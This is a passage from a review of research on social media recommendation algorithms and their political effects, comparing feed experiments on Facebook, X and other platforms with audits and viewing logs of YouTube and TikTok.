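None of the eight main attitude measures changed detectably. They included affective polarization, ideological extremity, ratings of candidates and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them, and calculated that their sample was large enough to detect a change of about 0.02 standard deviations in affective polarization. They also estimated 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, and none was significant after they adjusted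 for the number of tests.

One likely reason is that politics takes up little of a typical Facebook feed. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw. At that rate, the control group's average of 267 items a day would include about 18 political ones. Facebook is also only one source of information, and minds are hard to change late in a presidential campaign. A three-month experiment also could not undo any effects of years of earlier use. Finally, the researchers chose for ethical reasons to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it. Increasing it might polarize people even if reducing it does not make them less polarized.

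### Meta's emergency changes

The chronological-feed experiment compared chronological feeds with the algorithm Meta was running at the time. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and co-authors pointed out that this was not Meta's usual algorithm. Meta had introduced temporary emergency measures after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and these reduced the misinformation that the control group saw. A reader of the original paper could therefore conclude, perhaps wrongly, that Facebook's usual algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

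Guess and co-authors conceded in reply that their results might have been different if Meta had not changed the algorithm, but maintained that the results still stood. Random assignment gives a fair comparison between the two feeds as they were in those months, but the experiment cannot show how the chronological feed would have compared with the algorithm Facebook used in an ordinary month.

The criticism most weakens the finding about untrustworthy content and bears less directly on attitudes. If the emergency measures made the algorithmic feed milder than usual, they also made the two groups' feeds more alike, so any effect of the ordinary algorithm on attitudes would have been harder to detect. But Bagchi and co-authors did not show that attitudes would have changed under the ordinary algorithm. The like-minded-sources experiment ran over the same months, so the same caution applies to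 it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited regular American users through the survey company YouGov. They assigned each person at random to one of the two feeds, paid them a few dollars to stay on it, and surveyed them again after seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people.

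Before the experiment, 76% of these people were using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments. One covers the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and compares those who stayed on it with those who switched to the algorithmic feed. The other covers the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed and compares those who stayed on it with those who switched to the chronological feed.

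Switching from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed made people's opinions more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) was 0.04 to 0.21. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (41% compared with 33%), and less likely to cut back on using X.

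Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The estimated effect on the overall index was only 0.02 standard deviations. That estimate came from three times as many people, so a small sample does not explain the difference. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people said they supported.

About 85% of participants said they stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some installed an extension that recorded their feed, and 89% of them were on the assigned one when the researchers checked. The main estimates compare people by the feed they were randomly assigned, whether or not they kept to it. This keeps the comparison fair, since people who give up may differ from those who persist, but it usually makes an effect look smaller than it is for those who comply. When Gauthier and colleagues estimated the effect for compliers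 alone, it was very similar to the main estimate.

The extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, so the researchers could see what the algorithm favoured. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts increased much less, from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts by political activists on both sides were also more common in the algorithmic feed. The largest political difference was in posts from news organisations, which made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the algorithmic one. People who switched the algorithm on saw both more conservative posts and much less journalism, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

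### Why switching off might change nothing

Switching the algorithm off removes the ranking but does not undo people's choices to follow accounts they discovered while it was on. Suppose a woman switches to the algorithmic feed in July, sees several posts by a conservative activist and follows the account. If she returns to the chronological feed in September, the activist's posts will still appear in it.

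The data fit this explanation. Among people who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Follows of conservative activists increased most, while follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. That finding comes from a small group, since only 599 people in the whole study ran the extension at the end. And the researchers did not randomise whom people followed, so they cannot show that the new accounts caused the change in opinion. The algorithm might have changed people's minds in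 some other way, which then made them more inclined to follow conservatives.

Self-selection is another possible explanation. X users had to choose to leave the default feed, and those who did were slightly older, better educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. They may also have cared more about controlling what they saw, and such users could respond differently to the same posts. The comparison is random within each starting group, but users were not randomly assigned to those groups.

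The researchers tested this by giving more weight to people in one group who resembled those in the other in age, education and similar traits. The contrast between switching on and switching off remained. This makes the rival explanation less likely but does not exclude it, because surveys do not record every relevant trait. A direct test would assign new X users to one feed or the other from their first day, then switch some of them later.

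The results also appear to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the study was too small to test such differences reliably. It covered only X during one summer, months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump. Like Meta in 2020, X could have changed its algorithm during the study without telling the researchers.

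### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two whole feeds changes many things at once, but a browser extension can change one element and leave the rest alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used an extension to change only the hostile political content in X feeds, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 under a new title.

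The researchers used eight categories, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence or undemocratic practices, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A language model labelled a political post hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. The study took place in the summer of 2024, and participants were Democrats or Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political.

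Each of the 1,256 participants took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. Nobody's feed changed for the first three of the ten days. Over the next seven, the extension altered some participants' feeds. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts so far down that people would see them only after a lot of scrolling. In the other, it added hostile posts from the user's own side, taken from other participants' feeds.

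People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree feeling thermometer, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both results are statistically significant but imprecise. The confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

Hostile posts also affected people's moods, according to short surveys inside the feed. On a 100-point scale, anger fell by about 5 points when the extension hid such posts and rose by about 5 when it added them. Sadness changed in the same way by about 4 points. These differences had gone by the day after the experiment, when participants answered questions about their emotions over the past week. Hiding or adding the posts had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted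 things.

One treatment removed 91% of the hostile posts that people would have seen, and the other increased them by only 23%, yet the effects were about equally large. Perhaps a few additional posts from one's own side affect people as much as many ordinary ones, or perhaps one of the two estimates is off by chance. The experiment was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

### Six months of alternative rankings

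A week is short, and people might get used to a new feed. Stray and colleagues kept their altered feeds running on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. A panel of judges chose three of the five ranking methods in a competition, and the researchers added two of their own:

- "Uprank Bridging" moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
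- "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced some political posts with ones that went against type, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- "Add News" inserted articles from 95 credible news sources with varied politics, on topics that suited the user.

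Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 were in the control group. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations overall, partly because people felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side and wellbeing did not change significantly.

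Only two methods individually had a statistically significant effect on polarization. Adding news reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations, and demoting toxic posts reduced it by 0.042. Adding news was meant to improve people's knowledge of the news, but it did not.

The researchers had announced ten main outcomes in advance, and three of them changed significantly. If nothing had really changed and the ten were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one result below p = 0.05. The polarization result only just passes that threshold. It is more believable because the effects of all five methods were in the same direction, although the methods shared a control group and so were not five independent tests. The result also agrees with Piccardi's result for warmth towards the other party. Many people stopped responding, leaving only 3,739 responses in the final survey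 wave, but those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

People liked the altered feeds slightly less, with an index of their recent experiences on the platforms worsening by 0.038 standard deviations, a little more than polarization improved. Most of the decline came from adding news and challenging stereotypes. Both changes replaced or diluted posts that users had some reason to want, and Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that challenges to one's assumptions can be unpleasant. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute. X's existing ranking apparently did not maximize the time desktop users spent there.

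### Exposure and information on MovieLens

A feed that shows someone an item makes them aware of it and also suggests that it is worth their time. Awareness changes what people consider, while the suggestion gives them information, much as a friend's recommendation would. The political experiments cannot separate these two influences, but an experiment on the film site MovieLens did.

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on a film recommendation site. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. They then randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to an exposure set and one to a recommendation set. The site recommended only films from the recommendation set. It also showed users the titles and posters of films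 from the exposure and recommendation sets and asked how good they expected each film to be. The survey therefore brought films in the exposure set to users' attention without the site endorsing them.

Over six months, the 1,006 users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the exposure films and 3.2% of the recommendation films. These figures use a strict measure of viewing and cover the films that users saw in surveys or recommendations, along with close equivalents. A looser measure, which counted every new rating as a viewing, gives 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%. Recommendation increased viewing on both measures. Awareness alone made little difference on the strict measure but nearly doubled viewing on the looser one, so its exact share of the effect is uncertain.

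Recommending a film also made users 4.5 percentage points more likely to open its details page, from a baseline of 1.2%. Simply seeing a film in the survey had no such effect.

The changes in belief were much smaller than the changes in viewing. On average, a recommendation did not move people's expected rating of a film towards the site's prediction or make them surer of their own rating. It did so only for films they had been unsure about. Even when people were most unsure, their expectations moved by only about 0.05 of a star on a five-star scale. This probably understates the effect, because the researchers could not ask again about films people had since watched, and the recommendations for those films may have been the most convincing. A newer version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), concludes that information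 about a film influences choices more than awareness of it does, particularly among less experienced users.

MovieLens is an unusually favourable case. It is free and noncommercial and does not show films itself, so it gains nothing by steering people to one film over another. Its users come for advice. A post's position on a social feed also carries information, but it may indicate that the post attracts comments, which is a poor reason to believe what the post says.

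### Why the results differ

| Study | Platform | Sample | Duration | Change made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | Chronological feed | No significant change in attitudes; much less time spent |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook | About 23,000 | 3 months | No reshared posts | No detectable change in opinions; less news knowledge |
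| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | A third less content from like-minded sources | No measurable change in eight attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on | Opinions 0.12 s.d. more conservative; no change in partisanship |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Algorithm switched off | No significant change in opinions |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 727 | 10 days, 7 with altered feeds | Fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
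| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 529 | 10 days, 7 with altered feeds | More hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Five alternative rankings | 0.03 s.d. less affective polarization |
| Aridor and colleagues | MovieLens | 1,006 | 6 months | Films recommended, only shown, or neither | More viewing, mainly from recommendation; beliefs moved only where people were unsure |

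Neither of the two experiments that switched an algorithm off, the Meta team's in 2020 and Gauthier's team's in 2023, found an effect on attitudes. Switching the algorithm on did have an effect, and the accounts that people keep following after it is switched off could explain the difference. If that explanation also holds for Facebook, the 2020 result shows that a chronological feed does little to change the attitudes of people who have used the algorithm for years, but not that the algorithm never affected them.

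The experiments also removed different kinds of content. Nyhan's team reduced like-minded content on Facebook by a third, but uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%. Piccardi's extension removed nine-tenths of the hostile political posts, which had made up about a tenth of what people saw. The studies defined hostility differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But if hostility towards the other side is what polarizes people, Nyhan's team removed very little of it. The effects of the chronological feeds may have cancelled out, since those feeds reduced incivility on Facebook but showed people more politics and more untrustworthy sources.

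Differences in measurement matter too. Gauthier's index recorded movement to the right, while several of Nyhan's measures recorded whether liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative. If a feed pushed everybody slightly to the right, conservatives would score higher on those measures and liberals lower, and the average might not change. Both teams also measured affective polarization, and neither found an effect.

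The remaining difference could come from the platforms themselves. X has far more political content than Facebook, and its algorithm favoured one side. The same experiment on a platform with mostly recipes and family news might find no effect.

### Changed opinions, covertness and intent

These experiments can show whether opinions changed, but not whether the influence was manipulative. If X users changed their minds about the war in Ukraine because the algorithm showed them good arguments they had not seen before, this looks like persuasion. If they did so because the algorithm hid reports that would have corrected a false claim, it looks more like manipulation. The survey answers would be the same in both cases. Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account, but did not assess whether the posts were true or gave sound reasons.

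They also did not test whether participants realised that the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Piccardi's team did ask whether people had noticed a difference in their experience of X. About 74% had not, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. This suggests that people are bad at detecting a change in ranking, even when they know that an extension is running, but it does not measure how well they understand X's normal ranking.

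The experiments provide even less evidence about intent. X's algorithm may have favoured conservative posts because somebody wanted it to, or because those posts attracted more responses. An earlier study cited by Gauthier's team found that Twitter's algorithm prioritised right-wing content years before Musk bought the company. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents.

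The researchers had the clearest intent in these experiments. They designed most of the alternative rankings to change how people felt about their opponents, and the participants did not know which ranking they had. But the participants had agreed to take part in research, and moving insults down a page does not obviously exploit a weakness in how people make decisions. Influence on attitudes can therefore be deliberate and hidden without most people wanting to call it manipulation.

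### From small averages to millions of users

Effects of this size would be too small to notice in any one person, but they could matter on a large platform. If opinions on a question followed a bell curve, with half the public on each side, a shift of 0.12 s.d. would move about 5% of people over the midpoint, and a shift of 0.03 s.d. about 1.2%. Among 20 million users, that would be roughly a million people and 240,000 people respectively, and some elections have been decided by fewer votes.

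Stray and colleagues instead compare their result with the long-term trend. The gap between Americans' feelings towards the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so their reduction of 1.5 degrees equals around two and a half years of growth. However, a ranking that narrows the gap once will not necessarily narrow it again in the following six months.

Multiplying an experiment's average effect by a platform's population can be misleading, partly because the participants may not resemble other users. The shift of 0.12 s.d. comes from people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed, while about three-quarters of the sample had not. Applying it to all of X's users would be a mistake, because most had been on the algorithmic feed for some time and nobody recorded their opinions before that. The participants also used X at least several times a month, and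 occasional users would probably change less. An experiment that uses a computer-only extension might instead underestimate the effect of changing the whole platform, because it misses the hours participants spend on their phones.

A change in opinion also does not necessarily change behaviour. People who switched on X's algorithm became more critical of the investigations into Trump, but no more likely to call themselves Republicans. Many of those whose answers changed might have voted for Trump anyway. The bell-curve calculation counts everyone who crosses the midpoint as a changed vote, but most votes depend on several issues and on long-standing loyalties.

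A result after seven weeks also doesn't show what a year on the algorithmic feed would do. The effect may change if people run out of new accounts to follow or the news changes. Much of the influence may happen soon after someone joins a platform, in which case experiments on established users would miss it.

The hardest problem is that an experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand people and leaves everyone else's alone, so the people who write posts do not notice. If a platform changed the ranking for all its users, politicians, journalists and influencers would see which posts now reached an audience and write more like them. Economists call this a "general equilibrium" effect. Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that the Meta experiments could not measure it. Users given a chronological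 feed in 2020 still saw posts by people who were writing for an algorithm.

Stray and colleagues expect these wider effects to strengthen their result. If a platform stopped rewarding outrage, users would have less reason to post it, and those who become less polarized tend to share less polarizing content with their friends. That is plausible, but the effects could also weaken the result. Users might learn to express the same contempt in words that the software rates as compassionate, angry users might move to another platform, and campaigns disadvantaged by the change could spend more on advertising.

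Researchers could get closer to an answer by changing the feed ranking for whole communities at once, so that authors and their audiences experience the change together. They would then compare these communities with others that kept the old ranking. This would need the platform company's cooperation, because extensions and paid volunteers cannot reach enough people in one community.

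## Audits and usage records: does the system lead, or does the user?

Researchers can also study a platform without altering anyone's feed or asking the company's permission. They can audit it, which means testing it with their own accounts, or collect records of what real people watched. For years these two methods produced conflicting results about whether YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers. A third method, which combines them, has narrowed the disagreement but not resolved it.

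### Sock puppets, logs and counterfactual bots

Most audits use sock puppets, programs that pose as users. Each one plays a chosen set of videos to simulate a user's tastes, then records what the platform recommends. Researchers can run thousands of them without monitoring real users. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), which investigates whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan towards non-Indigenous content, uses sock puppets partly to avoid wide-scale surveillance of the children. Because sock puppets click whatever they are programmed to click, they can show where recommendations lead but not whether real people would follow them.

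Usage logs come from volunteers or from panels whose members let a company record their browsing. They contain real choices, but most list only the pages people opened, not the recommendations they ignored. Someone who watched ten conspiracy videos may have found them at the top of the homepage or searched for each one by name.

A counterfactual bot copies a real user's viewing history, then switches to following only YouTube's recommendations, while a second bot keeps copying the user. YouTube has the same information about both bots until the switch, so any later difference between them comes from the gap between the user's choices and YouTube's recommendations.

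### Did YouTube radicalize its viewers?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". In January 2019 YouTube changed its algorithm to demote far-right content, and it later said this had cut viewing of "borderline" videos by at least half. Nearly all the audits describe YouTube after that change.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) looked for a "pipeline" from milder to more extreme channels. The researchers sorted 349 channels into mainstream media and three other groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The Alt-lite flirts with white-supremacist ideas but denies embracing them, and the Alt-right openly promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers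 traced individual users through 72 million comments.

About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had commented only on the two milder groups in some earlier year. No more than 6% had started by commenting only on mainstream media channels. A comment doesn't necessarily mean approval, but the researchers read 900 comments from the three groups and found only five that criticised the video.

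This is good evidence that people moved towards the Alt-right, but weak evidence that recommendations moved them. The team collected more than two million recommendations in mid-2019 and simulated a user clicking on them at random. When the simulated user started at an Alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations, they reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, which matter much more on YouTube, they reached one about once in 2,000 attempts. The simulated user had no viewing history, so the test could not capture any effect of personalization, and the researchers avoided strong claims about the algorithm's role.

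### Supply and demand

*Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022) offers a different explanation. Some people always wanted far-right media, but broadcasters did not provide it. YouTube made it cheap to start a channel, so creators began to serve this audience, and recommendations helped creators and viewers find each other. On this view, the people whom Horta Ribeiro's team traced kept the same views and moved to channels that matched them better as those became available.

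The timing supports this explanation. According to Munger and Phillips, far-right viewing started falling in mid-2017, about 18 months before YouTube began demoting such videos. If the algorithm had been creating new extremists, viewing should have kept growing. They also compare the popular story to the "hypodermic needle" theory of the 1930s, which held that media inject opinions into a passive audience. Later research discredited that theory. They still consider far-right YouTube dangerous, mainly because of the committed communities that form around creators.

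Horta Ribeiro (2019), in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, replied to an early version of the paper. He noted that YouTube had banned the Alt-right channels ranked first, third and fifth by views, which could account for the apparent decline and is a serious objection to the timing argument. He also argued that hidden demand cannot explain why users migrated from milder channels. This is less convincing, because people with a fixed taste would migrate too if the supply of extreme videos was growing. He accepted that his team had not shown a noteworthy effect of the algorithm, but pointed out that this did not prove there was no effect.

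### What real viewers did in 2020

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record the recommendations on each page as well as the videos people watched, and surveys to measure viewers' attitudes. Earlier logs lacked both the recommendations and the attitudes. The study followed 1,181 Americans for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020.

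Only 15% of participants watched anything from an "alternative" channel, a category that includes Joe Rogan's, and 6% watched anything from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most of these viewers already held strong views. The researchers' model predicts that someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism in a 2018 survey would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and someone with the highest score would watch for 383 minutes. About half the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, such as from search engines or links on other sites.

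Chen and colleagues also defined "rabbit hole" strictly, with four conditions. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
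| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

These figures make it very unlikely that YouTube was routinely sending ordinary viewers to extremists in 2020. But the 0.01% is a share of all visits, most of which had nothing to do with politics, and 3% of participants would correspond to three million people in a few months among 100 million users. Chen and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound.

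The last two conditions also assume that a subscription reflects the user's own demand. Someone may have subscribed because of an earlier recommendation, much as people who switched on X's algorithm in 2023 went on to follow conservative activists. On YouTube, nearly half the recommendations beside videos from alternative channels led to other alternative videos.

### Where the recommendations led

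Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, gave 100,000 sock puppets the viewing histories that the 2019 simulation lacked. Each sock puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories. The researchers then recorded its homepage and had it follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

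They scored each video from −1 (furthest left) to +1 (furthest right) based on who shared it on Twitter. For instance, if the people who tweeted a video followed 16 well-known conservatives and 4 well-known liberals, its score would be (16 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.6, the threshold for "very right".

YouTube quickly adapted to the bots' politics. The first video on the homepage was very left for 58% of the very-left bots and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Following the trail made little difference to how extreme the videos were. The average score of the very-right videos shown to very-right bots rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, and the equivalent score on the left moved from −0.75 to −0.79. But the very-right bots saw 37% more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at the start.

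The researchers described these results differently in the preprint and the published version. The preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reported that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content", but the published version found no meaningful increase in extremity. People who cite the study as proof of a rabbit hole may be relying on the earlier wording.

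The published paper does report that channels on a list of 4,150 "problematic" ones rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the bots encountered at least one. That is compatible with the small percentages at each step, because a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives about a 33% chance of at least one encounter. The list includes QAnon and white-identity channels, but also channels labelled socialist or religious conservative, so encountering one is not always cause for alarm.

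Audits conflict on which side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing bias. *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) reports on an audit in which YouTube moved users away from far-right videos faster than from far-left ones. The two audits measured different things. A system can offer a right-wing viewer many right-wing videos and still let that viewer move away from them quickly.

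### Letting the recommendations take over

None of these studies compared a user's choices with what the same user would have watched by following YouTube's suggestions. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). They took viewing histories from a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They chose 125 histories for their main experiment, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who were rare in the panel.

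Four bots watched the same 60 videos from each user's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The second always watched the top sidebar recommendation, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage.

With centrist histories, the four bots ended up watching similar videos. With far-right histories, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the user, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Far-left histories gave similar results. On average, YouTube's suggestions were more moderate than these users' own choices.

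The team also tested how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. Bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist user watched. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. Someone who loses interest in such content may therefore keep seeing it on the homepage for a while.

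Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences, but their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the real users chose with recommendations in front of them. Suppose a sidebar lists 20 videos and 2 are far-right. A bot that picks at random watches a far-right video 10% of the time, while a user who always clicks on one of those two watches nothing else. By this method, YouTube counts as a moderating influence on that user, even though every video he watched came from its sidebar. The bots' results are still compatible with the cautious claim in *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* that the system "can facilitate pathways" to such content.

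The experiment also squeezed months of viewing into two or three days and covered only desktop users.

### Was the demand there all along?

The supply and demand view fits the records well, but they begin only in 2020. Chen's team measured participants' resentment in 2018, before recording what they watched, but by then many could have been using the older version of YouTube for years. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may have radicalized the most susceptible people before 2019. The counterfactual bots have the same limitation, since they copy a real user's tastes and provide no information about where those tastes came from.

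Later studies found a small, committed audience that subscribes to extreme channels and seeks them out. They would have found the same thing if YouTube had helped create the demand, so that claim is hard to refute, which is both a strength and a weakness. Hostile sexism and racial resentment also existed long before YouTube. Testing the claim directly would require the pre-2019 recommendation system, and Hosseinmardi's team knows of no way to recreate it.

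### Why drift in viewing cannot settle the question

Even a complete record of what someone watched might not show whether their preferences had changed, as with the clicks on quarrel videos in the ten-day example. Suppose a man's YouTube homepage in January offers 20 videos, 2 of them far-right, and he is three times as likely to choose each far-right video as each of the others. Far-right videos then make up 25% of his viewing (2 × 3 = 6, against 18 for the rest). By June, YouTube has adjusted its recommendations to his viewing, and 8 of the 20 videos are far-right. His taste is the same, but the far-right share of his viewing has risen to 67% (8 × 3 = 24, against 12).

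Now suppose the homepage still offers only 2 far-right videos in June, but he has become 18 times as likely to choose them. The share is again 67% (36 parts to 18). A log of the videos he watched would be the same in both cases.

A researcher could tell these two cases apart with a log that includes the recommendations, as Chen's did. But the log would not show what changed the viewer's taste in the second case. It might have been the videos, a new friend, a lost job or another website.

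This ambiguity affects the migration that Horta Ribeiro's team found. Activity on Alt-right channels rose steeply after 2015, which gave viewers more of this material to choose from. More people could therefore have started commenting on it without any change in what they wanted. Stable viewing doesn't prove stable preferences either, since a platform that demotes extreme videos may hide a growing appetite for them.

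### Which party the feed favours

Political amplification is easier to measure than radicalization because it concerns only what the system shows. A feed amplifies a party if it gives the party's posts more reach than a chronological feed would. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) could measure this unusually well because Twitter had kept a randomly chosen group of users, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Some of the researchers worked for Twitter, so they had access that outsiders lack.

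Later studies of the platform had broadly similar findings. X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in the 2023 experiment, and *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter amplified Elon Musk's account more than any other. Before the 2024 US election, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used sock-puppet accounts that followed only a few moderately partisan politicians and news outlets. The sock puppets' recommendations soon filled with like-minded accounts.

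*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter made visible before it became X, presents its results as a description of what users experienced, not as an estimate of the algorithm's effect beyond users' own preferences.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) report the largest recent audit of TikTok in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. Every week from April to November 2024, they set up 21 accounts on separate phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, they used most accounts to play up to 400 videos that favoured one party. For the next six days, they played whatever TikTok recommended. They analysed 323 successful runs.

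Accounts with a Republican history received about 11.8% more videos from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the other side. Much of the skew came from videos attacking Democrats rather than praising Republicans. The researchers calculated how the feed would have looked if TikTok had ranked videos by likes, comments, shares, followers and other public measures. None of their 48 versions reproduced the skew, and most leaned towards the Democrats.

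TikTok also has private data, including how long people watch each video. If attacks on Democrats held the attention of viewers in both parties, a ranker built without any political aim could produce the same skew. Ibrahim and colleagues think it unlikely that a private measure differs so much from the public ones, but they cannot rule it out. Their audit therefore shows that what TikTok recommended to these accounts was skewed, but it does not show whether anyone at the company intended this.

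Repeating the audit would be difficult. TikTok stepped up its bot detection just after the election, which ended the data collection early. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), passively watching partisan videos was not enough to give an account a clearly political feed, although it had worked in 2024. The difference may be due to changes in the platform or to details of how the accounts were trained. An audit may therefore find no personalization only because the system did not detect any preferences in its accounts' behavior. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a paper that re-examined earlier TikTok audits and refers to "poor reproducibility and short-term validity" in its title.

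### From what people see to what they believe

An audit can document that a feed gives a distorted picture of the world, which is part of what the trickery account of manipulation requires. But a sock puppet audit cannot show that the feed distorts anyone's beliefs, because its bots have none. Haroon and colleagues note that they could not analyse attitudes, and that their bots followed every "up next" recommendation, which real people do not do.

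Ibrahim and colleagues mention that young voters moved 10 points towards Donald Trump between 2020 and 2024, but their audit cannot show whether TikTok contributed. They also surveyed 1,000 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had come to include more content from their own side. These answers describe what users noticed in their feeds and don't show whether their opinions changed.

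Chen's team measured attitudes in both 2018 and 2020. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Participants mostly kept their positions relative to one another, which is evidence against dramatic conversions. But the correlations would be just as high if everyone had become more resentful by the same amount. They also cover all kinds of viewers, so they could easily miss a change among the few who watched extremist channels for hours.

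Showing how exposure affects belief requires experiments on live feeds. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) propose running them on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build and run feeds for real users. Such experiments could show how different rankings affect Bluesky's users, but they could not test YouTube's or TikTok's own algorithms.

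## Surveys and self-control experiments: do people want what they are shown?

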